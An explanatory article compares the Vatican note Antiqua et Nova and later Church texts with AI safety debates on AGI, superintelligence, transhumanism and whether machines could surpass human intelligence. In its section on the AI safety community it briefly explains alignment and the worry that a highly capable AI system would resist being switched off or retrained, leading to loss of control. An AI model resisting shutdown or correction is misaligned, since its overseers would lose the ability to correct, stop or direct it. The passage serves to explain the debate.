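# Antiqua et Nova on AGI, superintelligence and transhumanism, compared with AI safety debates

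## What is Antiqua et Nova, and where does it mention AGI and transhumanism?

*Antiqua et Nova* is a Vatican document on artificial intelligence (AI). Two Vatican departments, the Dicasteries for the Doctrine of the Faith and for Culture and Education, published it on 28 January 2025 with the approval of Pope Francis. The Latin title means "ancient and new" and alludes to a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. The subtitle calls it a note on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence, hence its short name, the Note. Most of its 117 numbered paragraphs concern AI that people had already encountered by 2025 at work, in hospitals and schools, in war and in faked videos.

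A few passages discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single AI system able to do any intellectual task a human can do, and superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all such tasks. They also touch on transhumanism, the movement to use technology to free humans from biological limits such as ageing. Finally, they touch on whether people can keep control of AI and whether it could cause human extinction. Secular researchers have debated these two questions for more than twenty years under the name of AI safety.

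### Who wrote it, and for whom

A dicastery is roughly a government ministry, headed by a prefect. Both prefects signed the Note: Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández for doctrine and Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça for culture and education. So did a secretary from each office, Monsignor Armando Matteo and Bishop Paul Tighe. At an audience with the four of them on 14 January 2025, Francis approved the text and ordered its publication. They dated it 28 January, the feast of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whose account of the intellect they adopt in ¶14.

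Of the Note's signatories, Tighe has the best-documented role in the events that led to it. The Irish Times, in *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican's Work*, traces those events to a Bay Area conference in 2016, where Silicon Valley executives, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, asked a French priest how they could contact the Vatican. This led to the Minerva Dialogues, yearly closed-door meetings in Rome between technology executives and Church officials, theologians and philosophers. Around 2018, Francis told Tighe to keep up the contacts. AI became a main concern after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and by the time the Note appeared, the Vatican had been talking with people from the industry for more than eight years.

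Tighe explained the purpose of the Note to Vatican News, in an interview that CBCEW, the Catholic bishops' conference of England and Wales, republished under the title *Bishop Tighe*. It was meant to bring together what different Church bodies had been working out separately: papal messages for the World Day of Peace and the World Day of Communications, the Rome Call of the Pontifical Academy for Life, and meetings with scientists at other pontifical academies. Bishops on their regular visits to Rome had also been asking for guidance. Tighe complained that newspapers present AI as everyone's salvation one day and the end of the world the next. He hoped the Note would take a middle ground without "any of the apocalyptic visions", though he did not say whose visions he meant.

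Far less is on record about Tolentino de Mendonça, a Portuguese cardinal and poet who heads one of the two offices and signed the Note. Neither Tighe's interview nor the account in The Irish Times attributes any paragraph to him, and a text signed by four people is poor evidence of what any one of them would have written alone. He spoke for himself at a Lisbon book event in September 2026, but about literature. *Tolentino alerta que inteligência artificial pode fazer esquecer o valor humano* (Comunidade Cultura e Arte, 2026) reports his argument that the danger is less that machines learn to tell stories than that people forget a story has value because somebody lived it first. This is close in spirit to the Note's treatment of embodied experience, but it has no bearing on AGI.

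The two dicasteries wrote Antiqua et Nova especially for those who hand on the faith, "including parents, teachers, pastors, and bishops" (¶5). They also hope to reach a wider public that shares the conviction that technology should serve the human person and the common good. Engineers and AI researchers are at most part of that wider public, so it would be unfair to criticize the Note for lacking a technical argument about AI risk.

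### What authority it has

Two departments wrote the Note, and the pope approved it and had it published. It therefore ranks below an encyclical, a letter in which the pope himself teaches and one of the weightiest forms of ordinary papal teaching. The Note is still official teaching, and the ethicist Alexander Filipović, in an essay also titled *Antiqua et nova*, classes it as a doctrinal note of the Catholic Church.

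The Note's purpose is unusual for the doctrinal office. *AI and the Vatican*, an essay on the document, points out that in recent decades the office has mostly used its notes to clear up doctrinal errors, review practices contrary to the faith, or reaffirm truths under pressure from the surrounding culture. The different purpose fits the passages on AGI, which mostly report opinions without challenging them (footnote 9, on transhumanism, is an exception). Tighe said in the CBCEW interview that the Note cannot be the final word because the field is still emerging.

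Two Vatican texts of 2026 bear on the same questions. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a study by the International Theological Commission, ranks below the Note, and its stated focus is transhumanism and posthumanism. The Commission advises the doctrinal dicastery, according to Zeale, and the study appeared on 4 March with the approval of Francis's successor, Leo XIV. *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo's first encyclical, ranks above the Note and is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May and published it on 25 May, as the Holy See Press Office announced in *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). It has 245 points, by the count of LaPresse (2026).

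### The passages on advanced AI

The Note has six parts. After an introduction, the drafters explain what AI is (¶7–12) and then set out at length what the Christian tradition understands by human intelligence (¶13–35). A part on ethics follows (¶36–48). Half the document, ¶49–107, then goes through particular fields, from the economy and healthcare to privacy, the environment and war, and the last ten paragraphs are a conclusion about wisdom. No heading mentions AGI, superintelligence or transhumanism. The relevant passages lie scattered:

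| Passage | Where it stands | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ¶9 and footnote 9 | "What is Artificial Intelligence?" | Hopes and fears about AGI and superintelligence; transhumanism and posthumanism in the footnote |
| Footnote 10, attached to ¶10 | "What is Artificial Intelligence?" | What even a convincing AGI would lack |
| ¶45 | "Helping Human Freedom and Decision-Making" | Control over systems that learn independently |
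| ¶101–103 | "AI and Warfare" | Existential risk, malicious use, human self-destruction |
| ¶104–106 | "AI and Our Relationship with God" | AGI again, and AI as an idol |

These passages make up eight of the 117 paragraphs, or about seven per cent, and two of the 215 footnotes. Education also takes up eight paragraphs (¶77–84). Eight is a generous count, since ¶103 is about weapons and ¶106 is about AI of any kind. The term AGI occurs in two paragraphs and one footnote, and "superintelligence" occurs once, in ¶9. Transhumanism appears only in footnote 9, together with posthumanism, a family of views on which humanity will or should give way to something else, or lose its central place.

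Antiqua et Nova mentions existential risk while discussing autonomous weapons, and its longer description of what people hope for from AGI opens a discussion of false gods. A reader from the AI safety world would expect both under their own heading, next to the question of control, which appears more than fifty paragraphs earlier, in ¶45. The Note does not connect the three. Any account of its position on superintelligence is therefore partly a reconstruction from remarks that serve other arguments.

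### Two descriptions of AGI

Antiqua et Nova describes AGI twice, in different ways. In ¶9, AGI is a single system that works across all cognitive domains and is capable of "performing any task within the scope of human intelligence". This definition is based on breadth, with the human range as the limit. Superintelligence is a further state that, according to some, AGI "could one day achieve". In ¶104, AGI is "a hypothetical form of AI that would match or surpass human intelligence" and bring unimaginable advances. According to the next sentence, some people "even speculate" that AGI could reach superhuman capabilities, which is odd because the definition in ¶104 already allows AGI to have them from the start.

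The difference between the two definitions is small and probably accidental, arising because several people drafted the text, but it changes which systems would count as AGI. A program that outperforms every living mathematician at mathematics but cannot plan a family holiday would not be AGI under ¶9, because it fails at something well within human ability. Under ¶104, the answer depends on what "human intelligence" means and whether excelling at one part of it is enough. The definition in ¶9 is easier to apply and closer to how AI researchers commonly use the term.

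Both descriptions rest on a contrast with "narrow AI", which *Antiqua et Nova* explains in ¶8 as systems for specific and limited functions, such as translating languages, classifying images or answering questions. When the Note appeared in early 2025, a single chatbot could already do all three, though it could not do everything a person can. The Note has no category for systems that are broad but not fully general, and much of the practical debate about AI safety concerns such systems.

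*Antiqua et Nova* takes no position on whether AGI will come and instead reports the views of others. "Many researchers aspire" to it, "some even argue" that it could become superintelligent or help humans live far longer, others fear that such developments could eclipse the human person, and still others welcome the prospect (¶9). The document attributes the optimism to "some circles of scientists and futurists" (¶104) and the concern about existential risk to "some AI researchers" (¶101). It gives no date or probability for AGI and calls AI's future capabilities unpredictable (¶102).

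Antiqua et Nova is somewhat sceptical in tone and uses the word "hypothetical" in both passages. But it does not call AGI impossible. Footnote 10 allows for "a future AGI" that appears truly intelligent, then explains why this would not change the document's view of what such a system is. The document firmly denies that the system would think, which is a separate question from what it could do.

### The AI safety community

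The "some AI researchers" mentioned in ¶101 belong to a loose community that works on keeping advanced AI from causing disasters. Some work at the companies that build the most capable systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at universities, at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, or for governments, as at the UK's AI Security Institute. Much of the early thinking came from philosophers and internet forums, years before there were systems worth testing. The community has no leader or formal membership, so comparing it with the Note means comparing an ongoing debate with an official text.

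Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was one of the speakers when Leo XIV presented his encyclical in May 2026, The Irish Times reported.

The community's central technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing out its goals, so it may learn something that merely tended to accompany the reward. For example, if the people who rate its answers prefer confident ones, training can produce a system that sounds sure more often than it is right.

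This mismatch is a nuisance in a chatbot, but safety researchers worry about it in a far more capable system that makes long plans and acts on them. Whatever its goal, such a system would have a reason to resist being switched off or retrained, because either would usually stop it from reaching that goal. If it succeeded in resisting, people could no longer correct, stop or direct it, a situation known as loss of control.

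Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid. The system may work exactly as its user intends, so solving alignment in the narrow sense of making AI obedient would not reduce misuse and could make it easier.

Either route could in principle lead to an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. For example, a worldwide tyranny that AI made impossible to overthrow would count as such damage even if everyone survived it.

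Beyond these definitions, people in the community disagree widely. Some expect AGI within a year or two, others not for decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and mean it literally, while others who work on the same problem full time put the chance of such a catastrophe at a few per cent. The community also disagrees about whether loss of control or misuse deserves more concern.

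The Note contains little of this vocabulary. "Existential risk" appears once, in quotation marks. "Alignment" does not appear as a technical term, but ¶45 ends with the question of how to make sure that AI is "ordered for the good of people and not against them", which is a fair statement of the alignment problem.

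## Does the Note deny that machines could surpass human intelligence?

Antiqua et Nova does not deny that machines could surpass human intelligence in the sense most AI researchers would have in mind. It accepts that machines already outperform people at many intellectual tasks, and it sets no limit on how many more could follow. It denies that outperforming people at tasks amounts to having human intelligence. The argument runs from ¶10 to ¶35, more than a fifth of the numbered paragraphs.

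### One word, two meanings

*Antiqua et Nova* starts its argument from an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". People who speak of machines matching or overtaking human intelligence assume that the word means the same thing for humans and machines (¶10). In AI research it has a functional meaning, by which a system is intelligent if it produces the right outputs, however it does so. *Antiqua et Nova* gives the Turing test as an example (¶11). In the usual version of this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell from the answers alone which is which.

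*Antiqua et Nova* uses a much wider concept of intelligence for human beings, taken from Aquinas, in which a single intelligence works in two modes (¶14). *Intellectus* is the direct grasp of a truth, and *ratio* is step-by-step reasoning towards a conclusion. Someone working through Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers uses *ratio* to move from line to line and *intellectus* to see that each line follows. Reasoning depends on this direct grasp because a chain of inferences needs starting points and links that are seen to be true without further argument. Footnote 18 cites Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* as a modern parallel, but the fit is loose because Kahneman's fast thinking is the mode that often leads people into error.

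The Note uses "rational" broadly, to include willing, loving, choosing and desiring, as well as the bodily functions tied to them (¶15). It says that people normally know nothing without a body (¶17), learn with and through others (¶18), and want the truth even when it is of no use to them (¶21). It also counts an artisan seeing a form in inert matter and a friend knowing the right word to say as exercises of intelligence (¶27).

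An AI system has no body and no childhood, and it learns from records of other people's experience (¶31). It has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think" (¶12). Antiqua et Nova therefore concludes that AI is a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it (¶35). Better performance would not change this, because even a future AGI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature" (footnote 10).

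Much of this is true by definition. If intelligence includes loving people and having grown up in a body, a computer in a data centre lacks it, whatever its test scores. That is a legitimate way to use the word, but nothing in these paragraphs bears on whether or when a machine could do all the work of a lawyer or a biologist. Thomas Banchoff, who directs a centre on religion and world affairs at Georgetown University, writes in Commonweal (2025) that the document "convincingly casts doubt on the prospects for truly human-level AGI". His claim holds only if "human-level" means having the same kind of intelligence as humans, rather than performing as well as they do.

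### Concessions and denials

Antiqua et Nova accepts that AI can outperform humans at many tasks. It says that AI generates text and images with a speed and skill that "often rivals or surpasses what humans can do", and that it finds solutions its programmers did not foresee (¶3). AI can supersede people in many fields, such as data analysis and medical diagnosis (¶9). A passage on empathy mentions "the realm of analytical judgment in which AI excels" (¶61). The Note also calls AI's future capabilities unpredictable (¶102), which strongly suggests that it does not assume a ceiling on them.

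The denials in Antiqua et Nova are about a machine's inner capacities, not its performance. AI can simulate an empathetic reply, but no AI application "can genuinely experience empathy" (¶61). The Note also holds that only a human being is a moral agent, who acts freely and accepts the consequences (¶39). Footnote 40 adds that understanding meaning and being creative both need "a personal subjectivity for their full realization". The word "full" seems to leave room for partial forms of these in machines, though the Note does not say what they would be.

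A Catholic who accepts all this could consistently expect machines to beat every human at every examination ever set.

### Permanent limits or present ones?

Antiqua et Nova is less consistent about whether AI's limits are permanent. Paragraph 31 says that AI's logical-mathematical framework "imposes inherent limitations", but the next paragraph says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". The word "currently" implies that this limit is not inherent and could be gone in five years. The Note also mentions that AI lacks a body, but this does not show that the limits are permanent, because engineers can put a model into a robot with cameras and touch sensors and let it learn from what happens to it.

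The word "currently" is probably ordinary caution that the argument does not need. The text would also be consistent if "replicate" meant outward imitation. On that reading, machines cannot yet give moral advice as a wise person would, and they may learn to, but there would still be no conscience behind the advice. This fits footnote 10 well, but ¶61 uses the same verb without "currently", and there it plainly means having real empathy as opposed to simulating it.

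In Commonweal, Banchoff calls the claim about empathy true for now but far from certain to stay true. He says the gulf between human and machine intelligence "may close" if scientists someday explain consciousness and free will in material terms and machines can replicate them. He still concludes that the two are "bound to remain qualitatively different", which is hard to reconcile with that possibility. The dicasteries cannot accept it because they hold that the reach of the intellect and the freedom of the will belong to a soul that transcends the material world (¶17). Their case for a permanent limit rests on that belief. A reader who does not share it is left with Banchoff's version, an empirical claim that future evidence could overturn.

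### Two things called functionalism

After objecting to a word with two meanings, *Antiqua et Nova* uses the phrase "functionalist perspective" in two senses. In footnote 10, it means the theory that the mind is nothing more than its functions, which physics or mathematics can capture completely. In ¶34, it means the habit of valuing people by the work they can do. Almost everyone would call the habit a moral error, but the theory is a respectable position in philosophy, and holding it doesn't commit anyone to the habit. A neuroscientist can think the mind is nothing more than brain function and still insist that a patient in a coma has the same rights as the surgeon. People can also have the habit without the theory, as when a factory owner who believes in the immortal soul values workers only for their labor.

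¶34 makes a weaker claim, that drawing too close an equivalence between human and artificial intelligence "risks" leading people into the habit. This is plausible as a remark about how attitudes gradually change, but it is no reason to think the theory false.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett defended functionalism for about half a century. He held that something is a mind because of what its parts do and how they work together, and that the material matters only for what it can do. An artificial heart, for example, is a heart if it pumps blood properly. A functionalist of this kind would not be persuaded by ¶31, and would say that knowing computers run on mathematics, or neurons on chemistry, is not enough to determine what the whole system can understand. Dennett thought that understanding comes in degrees and consists of many smaller competences, none of which understands anything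 by itself, and that a system with all of them would need nothing else in order to understand.

Functionalists would also object that ¶11 misdescribes their view, because they care how a system produces its answers. Judging by outward behaviour alone is behaviourism, an older and less popular theory. The philosopher Ned Block illustrated the difference in 1981 with an imaginary machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Most functionalists can agree that this machine has no mind, since nothing inside it works the way thinking does.

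None of this refutes Antiqua et Nova. Many philosophers with no religious commitments also doubt that function is all there is to a mind, usually because they cannot see how function would explain conscious experience. But ¶10–12 argue mostly against behaviourism, and functionalism appears only in a footnote.

### Superintelligence without understanding

People who worry about superintelligence mostly define it by what a machine can do, which avoids the dispute. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design a better one, which would design a better one still. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide public, concerns any intellect that "greatly exceeds the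 cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...". Bostrom calls such definitions "non-committal" on whether the intellect has any conscious experience, as the philosopher Andrea Sauchelli notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives.

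All three definitions are about capability, and the danger also depends on capability. A chess program calculates which moves are likely to lead to a won position and plays them. It can beat its opponent without understanding what winning is. If a system could predict the effects of its actions in the world as well as a chess program does on the board, and its goal conflicted with something people need, it could cause harm in the same way without being conscious. Russell makes the point with a thought experiment in which someone inspects a program and finds that, when run, it will carry out a plan that destroys humanity. Learning whether the program will be conscious would not change that prediction.

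So the safety worry would stand even if ¶12 were entirely true, and in one respect ¶12 supports it. Sauchelli separates superintelligence from "superwisdom": a system can be extremely good at achieving ends without being able to avoid terrible ones. This is close to what philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. A being with *intellectus*, drawn by nature towards the true and the good, might at least notice that its goal was monstrous. The dicasteries hold that machines have no such orientation, and many safety researchers are frightened for much the same reason.

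A defender of the Note can reply that the passage is about what a person is worth, not what a machine can do. The text supports this reading. The Note bases a person's worth on the dignity of being made in the image of God, not on skills or achievements, and holds that this dignity remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious person or an old person who is suffering (¶34). If machines did surpass everyone at everything, this point would matter more than it does now, because anyone who had based human worth on superior intelligence would no longer have grounds for believing in it.

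The reply mostly succeeds, but it fails where Antiqua et Nova moves from what machines are to how they will behave, as when it calls AI an extension of human power "like any tool" (¶102). Whether a very capable system would remain a tool depends on whether people could keep control of it, which an account of the human person cannot settle.

### An example: the local smoothing proof

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. It concerns waves that focus, as sunlight does in the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool. According to the conjecture, extreme focusing is brief, so the wave is much less concentrated at a typical moment than at its peak. Three mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. In *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, Yang Liang (2026)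 writes that the new proof covers every dimension and that its key is a newly constructed auxiliary equation. By the next day OpenAI had a second version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The dicasteries could accept all of this, since ¶3 and ¶9 already concede enough to allow for a machine that outperforms specialists. They would deny that anything in the system saw why the theorem is true, but they would not have to call the proof a trick or claim that people are still better at mathematics. Lean can confirm that each step follows from the last, which is the work of *ratio*, but no program tests for *intellectus*.

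A safety researcher would conclude that a machine can find a long route to a difficult goal that the best human experts had missed for 35 years. That is reason to expect more from such systems in other fields, at least where success is as easy to check as in mathematics. The researcher would not conclude that the system is conscious or an AGI.

Footnote 12 is harder to defend. It insists that machine thinking can only mean "calculative thinking rather than critical thinking", while human thought is creative by nature and "eludes programming". Devising a new equation to get round an obstacle does not look like calculation in any ordinary sense. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) contains mathematicians' reactions to an earlier batch of OpenAI results, released on 6 October. One, Roman Sauer, called the solutions to two problems "deeply creative". He also recognized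 one of his favourite tricks in both, which is to replace a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from a different branch of mathematics. So the models had learned from human work, as ¶105 would lead one to expect. But they had applied the trick to two problems that, in Sauer's words, "could not be farther apart", and he cites the common wisdom that human mathematicians also rely on a few tricks, skilfully reapplied.

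If footnote 12 is about what machines can produce, its claim was already doubtful when the dicasteries published it and now looks wrong. If it is about the subjectivity behind what machines produce, as footnote 40 suggests, its claim still stands, but no proof could ever count for or against it.

People with no interest in Aquinas nevertheless distinguish between producing a proof and understanding it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the local smoothing result, calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. A month earlier, Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians said they weren't learning much from OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations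 of fluid flow. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that people who understood the ideas in the 372 papers of 6 October could do many new things with them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre, unless one is happy to hand the understanding over to AI models as well.

The dicasteries and the functionalists do disagree about that last option. The dicasteries hold that a machine cannot take over the understanding, because it has none. On Dennett's view, a model that could explain the proof, simplify it and use its ideas on other problems would understand it about as well as anyone does.

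Filipović, who teaches social ethics in Vienna, thinks the dicasteries overlook that people always rely on technologies and other tools of knowledge to approach the true and the good. He thinks the omission does little damage because the document is not hostile to technology, but his point suggests another way to see AI, as a means of pursuing truth. On this view, the local smoothing proof is like an image from a new kind of telescope, and its value depends on whether the people who study it understand more.

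### What the encyclical adds

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV still holds that AI systems do not understand what they produce, but he is franker than the Note about how little anyone knows about them. He describes them as more "cultivated" than "built" and acknowledges that even their makers understand them poorly (¶98–99). Engineers similarly describe setting up a training process and then studying what grows from it.

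Both statements can be true, but if the systems' own makers barely understand how they work inside, the second has to rest on an account of what a human being is, as ¶12 of the Note does, rather than on an examination of the systems. An engineer who has no such account, and knows only that the system is poorly understood, would have to leave the question open.

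## Why does the Note reject transhumanism and call some hopes for AGI idolatry?

The two dicasteries reject transhumanism in a single footnote because they think it treats the human body as something to overcome. Their warning about idolatry, in ¶104, concerns people who look to a machine for what only God can give. The footnote is unfair to many transhumanists, and two Vatican texts from 2026 contain better arguments against transhumanism. The warning is sounder, though it applies to fewer people than a quick reading suggests.

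### The argument in footnote 9

Footnote 9 belongs to the sentence in ¶9 about people who fear, or welcome, the possibility that AI could eclipse the human person. In it, the dicasteries define transhumanists as people who argue that technology will let humans overcome their biological limits and enhance their bodies and minds. Posthumanists, on their definition, think such advances will change human identity so much that humanity "may no longer be considered truly 'human'". They then argue against both:

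1. Human dignity belongs to the person as "an inseparable unity of body and soul", so the body shares in it.
2. Both movements see the body "more as an obstacle" than as part of who someone is.
3. Both are therefore inconsistent with a proper understanding of human dignity.

The first premise comes from *Dignitas Infinita*, a declaration on human dignity that the Vatican's doctrinal office issued in 2024. Paragraph 16 of the Note explains that the soul is not a part stored inside the body as if in a shell. A reader who does not believe in souls can still accept much of this, since almost everyone regards breaking a man's arm as an offence against him rather than against his property.

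In the footnote, Antiqua et Nova condemns a view of the body, not any particular technology. The footnote includes a line supporting "genuine scientific progress", and nothing in it rules out a Catholic having a hearing implant or taking a drug that slows ageing. The argument therefore depends on whether transhumanists hold the view it condemns.

### Do transhumanists despise the body?

Most transhumanists would deny that they hate the body. The philosopher Max More, who did much to shape the modern movement around 1990, treats this charge as a common misconception in his essay *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (2013). He says that transhumanists want bodies that resist ageing and disease and have sharper senses. A pianist with arthritis finds her hands an obstacle because she cares about what they can do, and nobody would take this to mean that she despises them.

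Nick Bostrom had already answered the part about dignity in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He distinguishes dignity as a moral status that all human beings have equally from dignity as an excellence that people have in different degrees. He argues that enhanced people could have both without taking either from anyone else, because dignity depends on what we are and what we could become, not on our origins. The dicasteries would agree about equal status but not about its basis. Their basis is arguably more secure, since what people could become varies greatly between individuals.

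Christians also hope for a body that does not age or die. According to Church Life Journal's *Transhumanism's Exploitation of the Basic Human Need for Radical Transformation*, transhumanists and Christians start from the same premise, but Christians rely on Christ for the new body, while transhumanists expect to make it themselves. If that is the real disagreement, the objection to transhumanism cannot be that transhumanists want a better body.

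The International Theological Commission makes a subtler version of the charge in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*. It argues that modern culture exalts an ideal body that is always fit and young, while "the real body is not truly loved" (¶47). In its view, people come to treat the body as something they own rather than something they are. This is a fair description of some people, such as a man of forty who hates his face and spends his savings on changing it, but it is less fair to someone who just wants to avoid dementia.

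Mind uploading fits the charge in footnote 9 much better. The roboticist Hans Moravec described one version in *Mind Children* (1988). A robot surgeon opens the skull, measures a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that behaves the same way. Once the program matches the tissue, the surgeon removes that layer and starts on the next. At the end the skull is empty, and Moravec thinks the patient now lives in the computer. Anyone who agrees must believe that the patient was never essentially a body. The dicasteries cannot accept that view, though functionalists about the mind may well do so.

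*Why Christians Should Not Embrace Extreme Transhumanism* uses "extreme" only for projects of this kind, which would continue a mental life without the organic body. It argues that human beings are animals and that an animal cannot become inorganic, so the procedure would eliminate the patient. Even if a person is distinct from the animal, the procedure would still kill the animal. This objection does not apply to gene therapy or longer lives, but footnote 9 does not clearly exempt them.

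More would reply that an uploaded person could still have a robotic or simulated body and could choose its form. But this reply nearly concedes the point, because a body that a person can exchange for another is a possession.

### The posthumanists

The charge fails badly against one important group of posthumanists. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles wrote *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) partly because Moravec's surgeon struck her as a nightmare. She feared a culture of people who regard their bodies as "fashion accessories". She hoped for a posthumanism that was free of "fantasies of unlimited power and disembodied immortality" and celebrated human finitude, and most of this is compatible with Catholic teaching.

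*Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* distinguishes better between the two movements. Transhumanists keep human beings at the centre and want to improve them (¶14). Posthumanists in the strict sense question whether any human form deserves to be preserved, and they blur the boundary between people and machines (¶15). The Commission disagrees substantively with posthumanists here because it holds that human beings have a unique place in creation.

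Yet the Commission later repeats the footnote's complaint about the body, nearly word for word, in a critique of both movements (¶57). Two writers on its posthumanism reading list agree with the Commission about the body. Rosi Braidotti's *Metamorphoses* has the phrase "materialist theory of becoming" in its subtitle, and Cary Wolfe says that his posthumanism opposes "the fantasies of disembodiment and autonomy".

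### What the later texts add

Some of the Commission's other objections would hold even if transhumanists did not hate the body. One is that technology could split humanity into an enhanced class and a "primitive" remainder, and it is unclear who would decide which people belonged to each (¶59). Another is that a culture of perfection leaves no room for disabled people. The Commission holds that dependence and vulnerability are part of every human life, and that disability can be "an opportunity for good, wisdom and beauty" (¶118), though it acknowledges that the subject is sensitive.

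In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV takes up the same subject at greater length (¶115–128). He calls transhumanism and posthumanism an "archipelago" of views, which is more accurate than footnote 9's division into two camps. He warns that some lives will come to count as less worthy than others. This is a better objection than the one in the footnote, because people can value the body highly and still rank some bodies above others.

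The transhumanists' answer is partly a promise. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* (2005), which the Commission cites for its definition of transhumanism, lists wide access to enhancement among the basic conditions of the project. In his essay on dignity, Bostrom adds that there has always been a risk of one group deciding that another is fit for slavery, and that modern societies have laws and institutions to prevent it. No one knows whether those protections would still work if some people lived to 300 and others to 80.

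Leo also describes human limits as a place of growth. Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005) argues against this sort of claim. In it, a dragon representing ageing eats thousands of people every day, and wise men explain that this is natural and gives life meaning. The fable has some force against praising death for what people learn from it, but the Commission says that people must not resign themselves to all the limitations of life (¶1). It never says which ones they should accept. It asks how much enhancement is permissible and answers that people must balance what is technically possible with what is "humanly sensible" (¶55), which gives an ethics committee little guidance.

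González López (2025), in the journal Razón y Fe, proposes criteria that are easier to apply. A change to the body should have a proportionate therapeutic purpose, be just and non-discriminatory, and fit the Christian hope for the next life rather than try to replace it. A drug that delayed cancer and dementia by slowing ageing would probably pass if most people could afford it. Selling the same drug as an escape from death would fail the last criterion. González López calls this position a critical Christian transhumanism.

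Dante coined the verb *transumanar*, to pass beyond the human, for what happens to souls in Paradise, and the Commission uses it for the right way of going beyond the human (¶24). The Church Fathers taught that God became human so that humans might become divine. For Leo too, the true "more than human" is grace, a gift from God that no one can manufacture. The Commission therefore treats the wish to surpass oneself as part of human nature (¶23), but calls the transhumanist pursuit of it "self-deification" (¶161).

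Transhumanists do not seem to have replied to footnote 9 in detail, and the footnote does not address a position that Christian transhumanists had already stated. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *A Christian Transhumanist Confession* (2023) affirms the sanctity of human life and rejects engineering people to fill particular roles in society. It also warns that less suffering and more happiness may do no good "if we are not becoming better people". People who believe this could accept everything the dicasteries say about dignity while still seeing biotechnology as one of the ways God heals. The dicasteries call technological progress "part of God's plan for creation" (¶117). Catholic World Report's *CNA explains* recommends that Catholics talk with transhumanists who sincerely want to improve human life.

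### The idol that speaks

The charge of self-deification also explains the Note's position on AGI. Paragraph 104 first mentions optimists who expect unimaginable advances from AGI, then separately describes a temptation to turn to AI "in search of meaning or fulfillment" as society loses touch with God. Paragraph 105 calls it idolatry to put a human artefact in God's place. Treating AI as an "Other" greater than humanity, with which to "share existence and responsibilities", is therefore idolatry, but hoping that AGI will cure cancer is not.

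*Antiqua et Nova* argues that AI could be more seductive than older idols because it speaks, or seems to, while the idols in the Psalms "have mouths but do not speak". People design AI, train it on human writing and keep it running, so it is "a pale reflection of humanity". Anyone who worships it is therefore worshipping humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work" (¶105).

One literal example of such idolatry is Way of the Future, the engineer Anthony Levandowski's AI church, which became public in 2017 and whose stated purpose included the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". The Commission mentions requests for virtual blessings and exorcisms and warns of a "virtual God" (¶48–49). Few people go that far, and the dicasteries don't show how many do. They also don't show that the optimists and the seekers of meaning are the same people.

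The words "pale reflection" will also seem inaccurate if machines come to surpass people at most intellectual work, but the Note's argument does not depend on them. Catholics already believe that angels are created minds far superior to their own, and they may not worship angels either. In the Book of Revelation, John falls at an angel's feet and the angel tells him to worship God. A superintelligence, however clever, would still be a creature. The passage from the Book of Wisdom in ¶106 makes a similar argument, that the maker of an idol is better than the idol because he has been alive and it never has.

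The Note's idea that people might worship themselves through a machine has a parallel in early AI safety. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed building a superintelligence that would carry out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Humanity would then be guided by an idealized version of itself, which closely matches the Note's concern. Yudkowsky's purpose was more practical. Someone has to decide what such a system should do, and he wanted to stop a few programmers from imposing their own values on everyone else.

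### The transhumanist roots of AI safety

Yudkowsky and several others who were among the first to worry about superintelligence came to the subject from transhumanism. As a teenager in the 1990s, Yudkowsky joined the mailing list of the Extropians, the group around More. In 2000 he helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at first to bring about superintelligence quickly. Within a few years he had concluded that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous unless someone first worked out how to make it friendly. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

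Those roots show in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which gave the field its central concept. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the survival of intelligent life or its potential, so the term covers an outcome in which human life continues but humanity can never become posthuman. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, objects that this puts a nuclear holocaust in the same class as a fair and sustainable society that makes no major technological progress.

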